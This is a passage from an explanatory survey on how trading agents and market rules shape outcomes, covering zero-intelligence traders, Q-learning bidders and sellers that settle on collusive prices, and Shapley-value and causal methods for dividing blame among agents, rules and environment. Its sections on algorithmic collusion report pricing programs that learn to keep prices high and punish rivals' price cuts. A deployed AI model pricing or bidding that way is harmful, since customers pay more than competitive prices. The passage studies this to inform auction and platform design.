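Gode and Sunder also reported that prices in the constrained programs' markets converged toward equilibrium, as they did in the human markets. In *Zero is Not Enough*, Cliff and Bruten showed that this convergence depends on the shapes of the supply and demand curves. When the curves are asymmetric, the random traders' average price can be far from the equilibrium price, and a probability calculation can predict how far.

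Suppose five buyers each value one unit at 100, and ten sellers each have one unit that costs them 20. Five sellers must go without a sale, so competition among them should push the price down to 20. Now suppose the traders are constrained programs. Buyers bid at random between 0 and 100, sellers ask at random between 20 and 200, and each attempt pairs one new bid with one new ask. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, they trade at whichever price came first, with either order equally likely. The average price is then 60, halfway between cost and value. Adding another ten sellers would leave it at 60, because programs that miss a sale don't respond by asking for less. Yet every trade creates a gain of 80, so efficiency is 100% once all five buyers have bought.

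Cliff then built traders that adjust their prices with a simple learning rule. According to lecture slides by Cliff (2008), these traders reached equilibrium in markets where the constrained random traders had failed. In those markets, some ability to adapt helps explain competitive prices.

The efficiency result has held up better, and Brewer and colleagues note that Gode and Sunder had emphasized efficiency more than prices. But it too depends on details of the auction. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates the 1993 results and traces them to a previously unnoticed assumption about the trading protocol. In the original market, every trade cancelled all standing bids and offers, and the traders drew new prices. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* removes this feature and finds that avoiding losses is then no longer enough to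 make the auction efficient. Learning raises efficiency sharply without the new draws, but lowers it slightly with them. If Gode and Sunder had left out the new draws, the same replacement of agents would have suggested that intelligence matters a great deal.

The original claim survives only in a narrower form, that a double auction can produce much of the efficiency economists had credited to clever traders. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* supports this narrower claim in part, since the double auction was more efficient than other sequential trading protocols with or without resampling. The claim does not extend to prices in general, or to every version of the auction.

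### Changing rules for agents that cannot adapt

Random traders are also useful for testing rules because they cannot learn. If a new rule changes the outcome, it must do so directly and not through a change in strategy.

Ladley recounts how Gode and Sunder used this method in 1997 to find out which rules made the double auction efficient. A market can lose efficiency because traders make losing trades, because they miss profitable ones, or because the wrong traders trade, as when a high-cost seller displaces one with lower costs or a low-value buyer displaces one who values the unit more. Letting traders refuse losing trades removed the first kind of loss, and giving them several rounds to negotiate reduced the second. Public bids and offers, binding contracts and priority for the best price all affected the third. Smith's comparison with Chamberlin changed two rules at once, so it did not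 separate their effects.

In *Double Auction Dynamics* (2003), Gode and Sunder applied the same approach to price controls. In standard theory, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price should have no effect, since everyone can still trade at the equilibrium price. In experiments with people it does have effects, which researchers had attributed to traders changing their strategies in response to the ceiling. By Ladley's count, random traders reproduced five of the seven effects.

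A price ceiling could lower what random sellers ask even if it is above the equilibrium price. A seller with a cost of 60 who asks at random between 60 and 200 asks for 130 on average. If the equilibrium price is 100, a ceiling of 120 still reduces that average to 90. Gode and Sunder concluded that the human traders had adjusted too little to the ceiling. In line with this, a ceiling has no effect on prices in human markets if it is introduced after the market has settled and traders know what prices to expect.

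These five effects also appear with random traders, so strategic adjustment is not needed to explain them. This weakens the earlier explanation but does not rule it out, because people may not trade at random.

### The same learner in two auctions

With agents that learn, a new rule can also change what they learn. The clearest demonstration comes from auctions between Q-learning programs. Most of the time, such a program takes the action with the highest estimated long-run profit in its table, and occasionally it tries another at random. After each round it updates the estimate for the action it took:

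new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × highest estimate in the table)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and γ is the discount factor (δ in the previous section). Suppose α is 0.05, γ is 0.99, the highest estimate in the table is 35, and the estimate for a bid of 0.35 is 34. If the program bids 0.35 and earns 0.65, the new estimate for that bid is 0.95 × 34 + 0.05 × (0.65 + 0.99 × 35), or about 34.07. All other estimates stay the same, even if they are out of date. "Stateless" programs store only one estimate per action, whereas the pricing programs described earlier store separate estimates for each situation.

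In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) put two stateless programs into repeated auctions for an item that both value at 1. The programs could bid any of 19 amounts from 0.05 to 0.95. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction the winner pays the loser's bid. In a single round, the only equilibrium in either format is for both to bid 0.95. Banchio and Skrzypacz ran each format 1,000 times, with a million auctions in each run. Average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auctions and 0.24 in the first-price auctions.

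The learning algorithm and its settings were the same in both formats, so the payment rule caused the difference for this kind of agent. Equilibrium analysis would not have predicted this, because both formats have the same single-round equilibrium and repeated-game theory gives no reason to expect much more collusion in first-price auctions. If anything, schemes in which bidders take turns winning should be easier to sustain in second-price auctions.

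#### Why the payment rule matters

Changing the payment rule changes several things at once, so Banchio and Skrzypacz ran further simulations to separate them.

One difference is that bidding 0.95 is a dominant strategy in the second-price auction, which could make it easier to learn. A test of this explanation used auctions in which the winner pays a weighted average of the two bids, so that bidding 0.95 is no longer dominant. The programs still always reached 0.95 when nearly all the weight was on the losing bid, so dominance is not the main cause. They reached it less and less often as the weight shifted to the winning bid.

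Another possible explanation, that profitable bids are harder to find in the first-price auction, seems to account for little of the difference in outcomes. If both programs bid 0.35, a bidder can raise its profit only by bidding between 0.35 and 0.65 in a first-price auction, but can do so with any higher bid in a second-price auction. Restricting both programs to experiments with neighbouring bids removed most of this difference in how easily they could find profitable bids, but the outcomes hardly changed. When the programs started with a bias toward bids of 0.40 and experimented enough, they returned to competitive bids in the second-price auction and stayed low in the first-price one, so the difficulty of discovering low bids in second-price auctions does not fully explain the results either.

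The best-supported explanation is that the payment rule affects how far a program learns to outbid its rival. Suppose both programs bid 0.30, so each wins half the time and earns 0.35 on average. In a second-price auction, a program that raises its bid earns 0.70 whether it bids 0.35 or 0.95, so nothing keeps its bid close to 0.30. In a first-price auction, it earns 0.65 by bidding 0.35 but only 0.05 by bidding 0.95, so it learns to bid just above its rival. The rival starts losing, tries other bids and may also settle on 0.35. Each program then earns only 0.325 on average, while its table still holds the old, higher estimate for 0.30. Eventually both try 0.30 again, and the cycle restarts from low bids.

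To test this account, Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the programs an artificial push toward lower bids, and bids then tended to end up below 0.95 in both auction formats. This shows that a downward push is enough to suppress bids even in a second-price auction. The test is weaker evidence that the push that arises naturally in first-price auctions explains the whole gap, because the artificial push also changed the agents.

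#### Telling losers the winning bid

In these first-price auctions, the programs learned only whether they had won. Banchio and Skrzypacz then showed each program its rival's bid after every round, so it could calculate what every possible bid would have earned and update its whole table. In 500 runs, bids rose almost to the competitive level, with many at 0.90. When both programs bid 0.35, each now learns that 0.30 would have lost, so neither keeps the outdated estimate that used to make it lower its bid again.

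Both the information rule and the programs had changed, so this can't be credited to the rule alone. The original version updates one estimate per round and would not have used the rival's bid even if it had been revealed. Revealing the bid makes the better update possible, but the programmer still has to build an algorithm that uses it. Banchio and Skrzypacz also warn that firms could respond by switching to programs that remember past bids, which might use the information to take turns winning.

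Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, explain mathematically why the full update helps. Programs drift into joint high-profit play when they update their estimates for rarely used actions more slowly than the rest. Algorithms that update every estimate at the same speed avoid this and end up playing only undominated strategies. A deployer could therefore prevent the low bids by choosing an algorithm of this kind, and an auctioneer could help by supplying the information it needs.

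Google made a similar change outside the laboratory in 2019, when it moved its display advertising auctions from second-price to first-price and, at the same time, began telling bidders the minimum bid that would have won. The simulations suggest that the two changes could have opposite effects on revenue. Comparing revenue before and after the switch would not reveal the effect of either one.

### A rule with no effect on the equilibrium

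Some rule changes affect outcomes only by changing how agents learn. Banchio and Skrzypacz let their bidding programs in a first-price auction also submit bids from −0.3 to 0. No sensible bidder would choose one of these bids, and the programs never settled on them, but they converged more often than before on 0.05, the lowest positive bid and the most profitable one if they all made it.

The negative bids changed the programs' early experience. Originally, a bid of 0.05 won about 5% of the time against a rival bidding at random, so the programs soon abandoned it. With the negative bids, it won almost 30% of the time and looked more promising. A reserve price of 0.2, below which no bid can win, had a similar effect because bidding under 0.2 amounted to not bidding.

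If agents keep learning after a rule change, the change in outcome reflects both the new incentives and the agents' new experience. Computing the equilibria before and after the rule change helps separate these two effects. If the equilibria are the same but the outcome is different, as with the negative bids, the new rule must have affected how the agents learned.

### Steering buyers to cheaper sellers

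Online marketplaces can influence prices by deciding which sellers customers see. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut their prices, using both mathematical analysis and simulations with Q-learning sellers. Both methods showed that such rules could benefit consumers and the platform. In the simulations, however, the gains could require rules that take past prices into account and treat sellers unequally, because these make it harder for the sellers to share the market at high prices.

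The repeated two-price game helps show why past prices matter. In that game, the threat of permanently low prices kept prices high if the discount factor δ was at least 1/3. Suppose the platform now hides the higher-priced seller, which raises the undercutter's profit from 12 to 14. The condition becomes 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 6δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. Sellers with a lower δ will undercut, but more patient sellers can still keep prices high.

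Suppose the platform also keeps favouring the seller who cut its price first, so that this seller earns 9 per period instead of 6 once both charge low. The condition is then 10 ≥ 14(1 − δ) + 9δ, so δ must be at least 0.8. Both the simple rule and the rule based on past prices increase the immediate reward for undercutting, but the latter also reduces the punishment that follows.

### Changing when firms set their prices

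Most simulations of pricing programs assume that all firms change their prices simultaneously or strictly take turns. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, let two Q-learning firms change their prices at random times. Whenever one firm sets a new price, the other does so at the same moment with probability q.

Timing made a large difference to stateless programs. Over 100 runs per setting, they earned clearly more than competitive profits when they moved together and hardly any extra profit when q was low. When two programs both charge low prices, their estimates for those prices fall, and if they update together, they can switch to high prices together. If they move at different times, the first to switch meets a rival still charging a low price and earns little. In an illustrative run with only two prices, Conjeaud and colleagues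 changed q from 1 to 0 partway through. The programs had been alternating between high and low prices, and after the change they mostly charged low prices.

Among programs that respond to their rival's price, those that were given the rival's current price kept earning high profits even at q = 0, and they still punished price cuts. Those that were given only the rival's average price since their own last update earned barely more at low q than programs that priced at random, and they showed hardly any sign of punishing price cuts. These results come from only ten simulations per value of q, which is enough to reveal a gap this large but not to measure small differences.

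The timing rule also changes how informative the rival's average price is. When firms always move together, the rival's price stays constant between updates, so its average equals its current price. When firms move separately, the average mixes several past prices and may be a poor guide to the current one. For the programs that see averages, the experiment therefore changes both the timing of moves and the quality of the information, and either could have caused the collapse in profits. Moving separately would also have given each program fewer updates in the same amount of time, but Conjeaud and colleagues compensated by lengthening the runs and slowing the decline in experimentation.

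Petrol markets offer a rough comparison. Since 2001, Western Australia has required all petrol stations to change their prices at the same time, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues read the research as showing that this rule raised prices and encouraged tacit collusion, whereas a German scheme that published prices without fixing when they could change increased competition. This difference fits the simulations, but the two markets differ in many other ways, and the Australian stations' prices were not necessarily set by learning programs.

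### Agents that misunderstand the game

A replacement agent may play a different game from the one the experimenter has in mind. Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, showed how easily this can be mistaken for an unusual preference. They gave each participant a card redeemable for $2 and asked for the lowest price at which the participant would sell it. They then drew a price at random. If the drawn price was at least as high as the stated one, the participant sold the card at the drawn price. Otherwise the participant redeemed it for $2.

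The best price to state for the $2 card is exactly $2. The drawn price determines the payment, so stating more than $2 cannot raise it. Someone who states $3 will turn down a drawn price of $2.50 and end up with $2. Many participants stated other prices, and their choices fitted the mistaken belief that they would receive the price they stated, which would make it sensible to ask for more than $2. An observer who assumed everyone understood the rules would conclude that some people valued a $2 card at $3.

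The same mistake could mislead someone who replaces one bidding agent with another. If a language model in a second-price auction misreads the rules and bids as if the winner pays its own bid, it will bid less than the item is worth to it. An experimenter could mistake these low bids for a low valuation or an attempt to collude. Cason and Plott's experiment revealed this kind of error by using an object of known value. An experimenter can also ask a language model to calculate the payment in several made-up auctions before it bids. This check matters when a study changes rules that are described only in words.

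The design of a Q-learning program can contain an error similar to a person misreading the instructions. Banchio and Mantegazza point out that a stateless program estimates the value of each action as though the payoff depended on that action alone. In a game, the payoff also depends on what the other agents do, and they are learning too. The experimenter must then determine whether low bids under a new rule result from the rule or from this error.

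### Settings and random seeds

Results from learning agents also vary with settings that are easy to overlook. Banchio and Skrzypacz found that low bids in the first-price auction were harder to sustain with three bidders at their usual discount factor of 0.99, but returned at 0.999. Someone who tried only 0.99 might have concluded that adding a bidder solved the problem of low bids. Results can also differ by chance from run to run. The second-price runs all ended at the same bids, but the first-price runs ended at widely different ones, so a few random seeds could have given a poor estimate of the average.

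In *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid*, Rawat (2023) varied ten factors together, including the auction format, the number of bidders, the discount factor and the way the programs updated their tables. Across 1,024 runs with Q-learning bidders, average revenue was 0.819 in first-price auctions and 0.813 in second-price auctions, a difference small enough to be chance. These averages are not directly comparable with Banchio and Skrzypacz's 0.24 and 0.95, because they include programs that ignore the future and programs that update every estimate at once, both unlike those in the earlier study.

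The near-tie also combines effects that cancel out. Rawat's estimates imply that the first-price format raised revenue by about 0.06 with two bidders and lowered it by about 0.05 with four. Banchio and Skrzypacz found the opposite with two bidders, so their result does not hold for Q-learning in general.

Other kinds of agents change the comparison again. First-price auctions brought in less revenue than second-price auctions when the bidders were contextual bandits, which learn to predict each bid's payoff from information available before the auction. They brought in more when the bidders used pacing programs, which raise or lower bids to spread a fixed budget over many auctions. Rawat notes that the major advertising platforms rely mainly on pacing, so a platform that adopted second-price auctions because of experiments with Q-learning could lose revenue.

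## How can one outcome be divided between agents and rules?

In an invented example, a trading platform replaces its trading programs and changes its rules in the same week, and the harm to its customers rises from 0 to 70. Experiments like those in the previous section could show what happens when only the programs or only the rules change.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Old agents | 0 | 20 |
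| New agents | 10 | 70 |

If the agents change first, harm rises by 10, and the new rules then add 60. If the rules change first, they add 20 and the new agents add 50. The agents' share is therefore 10 or 50, depending only on which changes first.

The order matters because the two changes do more harm together than separately. The interaction effect is the part of the outcome that appears only when the new agents meet the new rules:

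70 − 10 − 20 + 0 = 40

The size of the interaction effect depends on whether the analyst measures changes in harm as differences or as multiples. If new agents alone raise harm from 1 to 2, new rules alone raise it from 1 to 3, and both together raise it to 6, the interaction effect in differences is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. An analyst who uses multiples would find no interaction, because 2 × 3 = 6.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members, averages each factor's contribution over all the orders in which the factors can be added. On the platform, the agents get (10 + 50)/2 = 30 and the rules get (20 + 60)/2 = 40. Each factor receives its separate effect plus half of the interaction.

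The equal split is a convention that follows from conditions the Shapley value has to meet. One condition lets the analyst divide the interaction of 40 separately from the rest. Another gives equal shares to two factors that make the same difference in every combination. Neither factor contributes to the interaction without the other, so each must get 20. No measurement of the platform could confirm or refute the equal split. A regulator who takes the new rules as given could just as consistently attribute the whole interaction to the agents.

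The shares also depend on how the analyst lists the factors. Suppose the new rules are a new fee and a new type of order, and neither has any effect without the other. If the analyst lists them as separate factors, the Shapley value splits the interaction between agents and rules three ways instead of two. The agents' share then falls from 30 to 23.3, although the platform is the same.

### Policies that depend on the game

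The table treats agents and rules as independent, but agents usually learn their policies in response to the rules and payoffs. The causal games of Hammond and colleagues make this dependence explicit. A causal game is a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs, with arrows showing what influences what and what each agent observes. Each decision has an additional variable for the agent's decision rule, which is its policy for that decision. Each chance event or payoff has one for the mechanism that produces it, such as a probability or a formula. More arrows show which mechanisms and other decision rules matter to an agent when it chooses a decision rule.

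The job-market game from the first section shows how such a query works. A job is worth 5 to the worker, and going to university lowers a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 and a lazy worker's by 2. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 by turning a hard worker away. In one equilibrium, every worker goes to university and the firm's hiring system, whose only input is whether a worker has a degree, hires only graduates. With equal numbers of both types, the firm then earns 0.5 on average.

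Making the degree harder, so that attending lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 6, could raise the firm's profit but does not guarantee it. If the agents cannot adapt, lazy workers still attend and the firm still hires them, so it still earns 0.5. If they can adapt, lazy workers stay away, because attending now lowers their payoff by more than the job raises it. In one equilibrium of the new game, hard workers attend, the system hires only graduates, and the firm earns 1.5. In another, nobody attends, the system hires everyone, and the firm still earns 0.5. Hammond and colleagues designed their framework for questions such as whether a change raises an agent's payoff in every equilibrium.

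A two-by-two table of the firm's profit would not show the role of the degree. The new policies in this example are the ones used in the equilibrium where only hard workers pursue the degree.

| | Degree costs lazy workers 2 | Degree costs lazy workers 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Old policies | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| New policies | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The Shapley value assigns the entire gain of 1 to the policies and none to the harder degree, even though lazy workers stay away only because the degree is harder. The table shows that the gain came through the policies, but not why the policies changed. The full effect of the harder degree includes the policy changes it causes, so the analyst has to measure it by comparing the top-left cell with the bottom-right one.

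### Dividing blame within a team

Much of the work on attribution divides an outcome only among the agents. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, studied teams that share a single reward. The blame to be divided is the difference between the reward the team would get under the best joint policy and the reward it gets under its actual policies. For each subgroup, the analyst calculates how much the team would gain if that subgroup switched to its best policies and everyone else kept their actual ones. Several formulas can turn these gains into a score for each agent.

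One test has four agents that each choose an upper or a lower level at every step. The team gains 1 if at least *m* of them choose the lower level and loses 1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper level, so they are equally at fault.

- "Marginal contribution" charges each agent with what it could have gained by changing alone. When *m* is 1, any agent could have fixed the problem, so each gets the full shortfall and the total blame is four times too large. When *m* is 2, no agent could have fixed it alone, so nobody gets any blame.
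- The Banzhaf index averages an agent's contribution over every possible subgroup of the others. When *m* is 2, an agent completes the required pair in three of the eight subgroups, so it gets 3/8 of the shortfall. The four scores add up to 1.5 times the shortfall.
- The Shapley value gives each agent a quarter of the shortfall whatever *m* is.

The Shapley value has a different flaw. It can assign an agent more blame for performing better. In another test, one agent steered across a grid with hazards, and a second could overrule it but incurred a penalty for doing so. The second agent performed best when it had an accurate model of the first, but its Shapley blame was not lowest in that case. Triantafyllou and colleagues proved that no method can always distribute the whole shortfall, treat equal contributors equally, give no blame to agents that make no difference, and avoid increasing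 an agent's blame for performing better, all at once. They conclude that there is no single best method.

None of these formulas can assign anything to the rules. A team that plays as well as its rules allow has no shortfall, however bad the rules are. The method is meant for cooperative teams, but it is easy to misapply to self-interested agents. If an analyst treated the drivers in Braess's road network as a team, the formulas would attribute to them the 15.3 minutes that each loses compared with central control, even though each was already taking the fastest route available.

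### Causes with a backup

An outcome is overdetermined if each of two causes would have been enough without the other, as with price matching and the common owner in the first section. Suppose the platform's harm is 70 with new agents, new rules, or both, and zero with neither. The Shapley value assigns 35 to each factor. It would assign the same shares if the harm of 70 appeared only when both were new. But undoing one change removes all the harm if both factors are necessary, and none of it if either is sufficient. The interaction effect distinguishes the two cases, since it is +70 when both factors are necessary and −70 when either is sufficient.

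The usual legal test, which counts an action as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it, also fails when an outcome is overdetermined. Neither factor passes the test alone, although the two pass together. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more permissive test, in which the analyst may hold some other actions at their actual values while removing the suspected cause.

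Policies complicate this, because agents react to one another. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) gives the example of an assassin who has two chances to poison a victim's water and always does so unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons it at the first chance and the victim dies. Without the first poisoning, the assassin would have used the second chance and the victim would still have died, so the first poisoning alone fails the but-for test. Halpern and Pearl's definition gives the sensible answer that the first poisoning caused the death, because it lets the analyst hold the second action fixed at what the assassin actually did, which was nothing.

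The same definition gives a strange answer in another example. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water, and the assassin, who sees this, poisons the wine. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if the antidote had been in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned it. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome. Similarly, if a rival responds to price cuts, an analyst of pricing programs would be wrong to hold the rival's later prices fixed when calculating what a price cut would have earned.

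Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition of cause that can include an agent's action only if the agent would have had the same information in the hypothetical case as when it acted. When they compared definitions on the card game Goofspiel, Halpern and Pearl's definition violated this condition for at least two actions in most games with 12 actions in total. They then corrected this and a related problem, and the maximum total change in the agents' degrees of responsibility was between 50% and 112%, depending on the formula. Two competent analysts who agree on every fact about a game could therefore still disagree substantially about each agent's responsibility.

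### Following one action to its outcome

Later work includes the environment in the division. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) simulated a clinician and an AI system treating a patient with sepsis. The AI recommended a treatment in each round, and the clinician could override it. In one run the treatment failed, and they asked what would have happened if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation.

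1. The analyst uses the record to infer which chance events could have produced this run.
2. The simulator replays the run with those chance events and the changed action, and lets the patient's condition and all later decisions respond. The treatment now succeeds with probability 0.82, which is the total effect of the change.
3. The simulator replays the run with the original action at step 10, but makes the clinician and the AI take the later actions they would have taken after the changed one. This gives 0.374, or 45.6% of the total, which is the part that works through the agents.
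4. The analyst subtracts this from the total and attributes the remaining 0.446, or 54.4%, to changes in the patient's condition.

The Shapley value then divides the agents' part, attributing about 26.5% of the total effect to the AI's later recommendations and about 19% to the clinician's later decisions. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that this could refine judgments of blame, since a clinician might be expected to foresee how a treatment affects the patient but not how an unfamiliar AI will react.

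The 54.4% depends partly on the order that the formula uses, because the subtraction in the last step gives the entire interaction to the patient's condition. The analyst could instead have let only the patient's condition respond first, and then attributed the remainder to the agents. In the platform example, the same choice of order made the agents' share either 10 or 50. In a test on a grid, the effects through the agents and through the environment, each measured separately, did not add up to the total.

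Another test covered 600 failed treatments and 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the probability of success by at least 0.8. The separate effects of the AI and the clinician differed from their combined effect by up to 95%, so dividing the interaction between them required a rule. As expected, the simulated clinician's Shapley score fell as the clinician trusted the AI more, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode the AI. This is some evidence that the scores follow actual influence.

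The grid test produced a less intuitive score. A language model that gave instructions to two agents moving objects scored zero, even though it changed its instructions when the researchers forced one of the agents to pick up a different object. The model could affect the grid only through the other agents, and the method attributes each agent's actions to that agent. The test described in the first section, which removed agents altogether, found that orchestrators were among the most important agents. The two methods could therefore give opposite answers about whether a coordinating agent caused a failure.

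The patient's 54.4% describes how one action's effect reached the outcome, not the rules' share of it, because the simulator's rules were the same in every replay. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the treatment would have succeeded under a different rule, such as one requiring a second clinician to approve each treatment.

These replays also need assumptions that no one can verify from any record. Suppose half of all patients survive with treatment A and half with treatment B, and a patient who received A has died. B would not have saved this patient if the same patients survive under both treatments, but it would have if B saves exactly those whom A fails. Both models fit the survival rates perfectly. Triantafyllou and colleagues choose among such models by restricting how the same chance events can play out under different actions, and acknowledge that assumptions of this kind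 often fail in practice.

### Extreme events among language-model agents

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) applied the Shapley value to every action in a simulation. They used five language models in simulations of an economy, a stock market and a social network, each with 10 to 20 agents. They counted an event as extreme when a measure of risk, such as the unpredictability of inflation or the spread of opinions, passed a threshold set by experts.

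To score the actions, the method first replaces every action in the run with a "safe" one. It then restores the real actions one at a time in random order and records how much each changes the final risk. An action's score is its average change over 1,000 random orders. Adding up the scores by agent, time step or type of action indicates which ones contributed most to the event.

Tang and colleagues tested the scores by replacing the highest-scoring actions with safe ones. In the stock market with GPT-4o mini, replacing the top ten actions reduced risk by 60%, compared with about 1% for ten random actions. The method did better than its competitors in most settings, but not all. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three actions increased risk by 32%, compared with 86% for three random actions. The test also favours the method somewhat, because it uses the same safe replacements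 as the scoring.

They also conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. Their evidence is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all agents contribute equally and close to 1 when one agent contributes nearly everything. It averaged between 0.46 and 0.61 in the economy, depending on the model, but only between 0.33 and 0.40 in the social network. The absolute values of twenty random draws from a bell curve centered on zero would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.39, so the social-network result is weak evidence that a few agents were responsible.

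#### The choice of baseline

Every score is relative to the safe action. The safe action is to hold in the stock market, to do nothing in the social network, and to work and spend a fixed proportion of 0.8 in the economy. Suppose a trader's purchase leads to a risk of 5, while holding would have led to 2 and selling to 9. The purchase added 3 to the risk compared with holding, but reduced it by 4 compared with selling. Holding is a reasonable baseline for a trader, but choosing it is a judgment about what the trader should have done.

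#### Replayed actions

The agents do not respond to anything during the replays, because each action is either the original or the safe replacement. This is even more restrictive than a frozen-policy test, in which agents can still react according to their old policies. If one trader's sale frightened another into selling, removing the first sale leaves the second in place. The second trader then gets the full score for a sale it would not otherwise have made.

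#### No share for the rules

The scores always add up to the whole difference in risk between the real run and the safe one, so none of it is assigned to the rules. In the social network, for example, a fixed formula in the simulator makes an agent's opinion more extreme whenever its post gets more likes than dislikes. This formula could be the main cause of polarisation, and a weaker version might prevent it. But if nobody posts or reacts in the safe run, the formula has no effect and opinions stay calm, so the method attributes all the polarisation to posts, likes and dislikes.

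Scores can also attribute a deployer's decision to an agent. In one stock-market run, Tang and colleagues compared the instructions of two agents and found that the high-risk agent was told to invest for the short term and the low-risk agent for the long term. The scores correctly identified the high-risk agent, but whoever wrote its instructions may have been the more important cause.

### Giving the rules a share

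To assign the rules a share of the outcome, the analyst has to include them among the factors being changed. The analyst then has to run the agents again under a specific alternative set of rules, because their recorded actions cannot show how they would behave under different rules.

The computation required rises quickly with the number of factors. In the simulated economy, an average run had about 338 actions, which gives more than 10^100 possible combinations. Sampling 1,000 orders of the actions reduces this to about 338,000 replays, and on small examples with 20 actions the sampled scores were nearly identical to the exact ones. Each replay takes fairly little computation because the language models make no new decisions. The search for actual causes also has to deal with a rapidly growing number of combinations. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized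 Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses Monte Carlo tree search to concentrate on the more promising ones. Neither method removes the need to retrain agents that learn. Ten factors with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, and these agents would need several training runs for each. When the agents are no longer available to run, the analyst has to work from records.

With only two factors, the full table is more useful than the shares for choosing a remedy. On the trading platform, the table shows that restoring the old rules would leave 10 of the 70 units of harm, and restoring the old agents would leave 20. The Shapley value assigns 40 units to the rules and 30 to the agents, and subtracting these shares from 70 would wrongly predict that 30 and 40 units would remain.

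## Are the high prices of learning algorithms a strategy or a by-product of learning?

Researchers agree that Q-learning programs often settle on high prices in simulated markets, but disagree about why. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, which makes undercutting unprofitable. Or undercutting may be profitable, and the programs have failed to discover this. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call the first case genuine collusion and the second spurious.

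Customers pay too much in either case, but spurious collusion should be easier to break because a firm with a better program would find the profitable price cut and make it. If rivals genuinely punished price cuts, even a better program would leave its price unchanged.

### The forced undercut

The dispute began with Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, the study behind the simulated market in the first section. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, choose simultaneously among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. If they charge p₁ and p₂, seller 1 sells

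q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

and seller 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The final 1 stands for customers who buy from neither. At the one-shot Nash price of about 1.47, each seller earns 0.22 per period, and at the monopoly price of about 1.93 each earns 0.34. A seller who drops to 1.66 while the other stays at 1.93 earns 0.41 and leaves the other with 0.20, so the temptation is the same as in the two-price game.

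A program that sees both of the last prices can face 15 × 15 = 225 situations, so its table has 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The program starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to the price with the highest estimate. In the main experiment, random choices alone give each entry about 20 trials, and the discount factor is 0.95. Training stops once the preferred price in every situation has stayed the same for 100,000 periods.

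Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is the extra profit above the Nash level as a share of the extra profit a monopoly would make. It averaged 85% over 1,000 sessions. The collusion index, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used later, is the same ratio calculated with prices:

collusion index = (average price − Nash price) / (monopoly price − Nash price)

Both measures describe only the outcome. To learn about the cause, Calvano and colleagues first made punishment useless. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, the profit gain fell to 16%, and programs with no memory of past prices also earned little extra. (A gain of about 12% can arise just because the exact Nash price is not among the 15 options.) However, the gain rose slightly instead of falling further as the discount factor dropped below 0.35, possibly because the discount factor also affects how quickly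 the programs learn.

In their main test, the forced undercut, they let a trained pair settle and then made one program charge, for one period, the price that maximised its immediate profit. That program then returned to its learned policy, while the other followed its own throughout. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods.

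Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment, partly because the undercut reduced the undercutter's discounted profits in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%. They also cited the response to small price cuts. When they forced one program to lower its price from 1.78 to 1.74, both programs charged about 1.55 in the next period. They argued that a system that mechanically returns to its resting point after a disturbance would be unlikely to move further away first.

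### High prices without punishment

Learning programs can also reach high prices in markets where they cannot punish each other. In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023), two sellers offer identical goods that cost 2 to produce, and customers buy from the cheaper one at any price up to 10. The programs ignore future profit and remember no past prices. The only Nash equilibrium prices are 2.03 and 2.13, just above cost.

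Programs that updated only the estimate for the price they had just charged settled at a median price of about 8.4. Programs that also calculated what every alternative price would have earned, and updated all their estimates, never settled above 2.13. They took about 115 periods to settle, compared with 4,550 for the first group.

The slower programs get stuck because of how they explore. Their estimates for all prices start between 10 and 20, higher than any profit they could make, so each price they try earns less than its estimate and they move on to another. Suppose a program tries 7.9 several times while its rival is cheaper. It sells nothing, and its estimate for 7.9 falls toward zero. If both programs later charge 8, they split the market and earn 3 each. Charging 7.9 would now win the whole market and earn 5.9, but the program will not try that price again if its estimate for it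 has fallen below 3.

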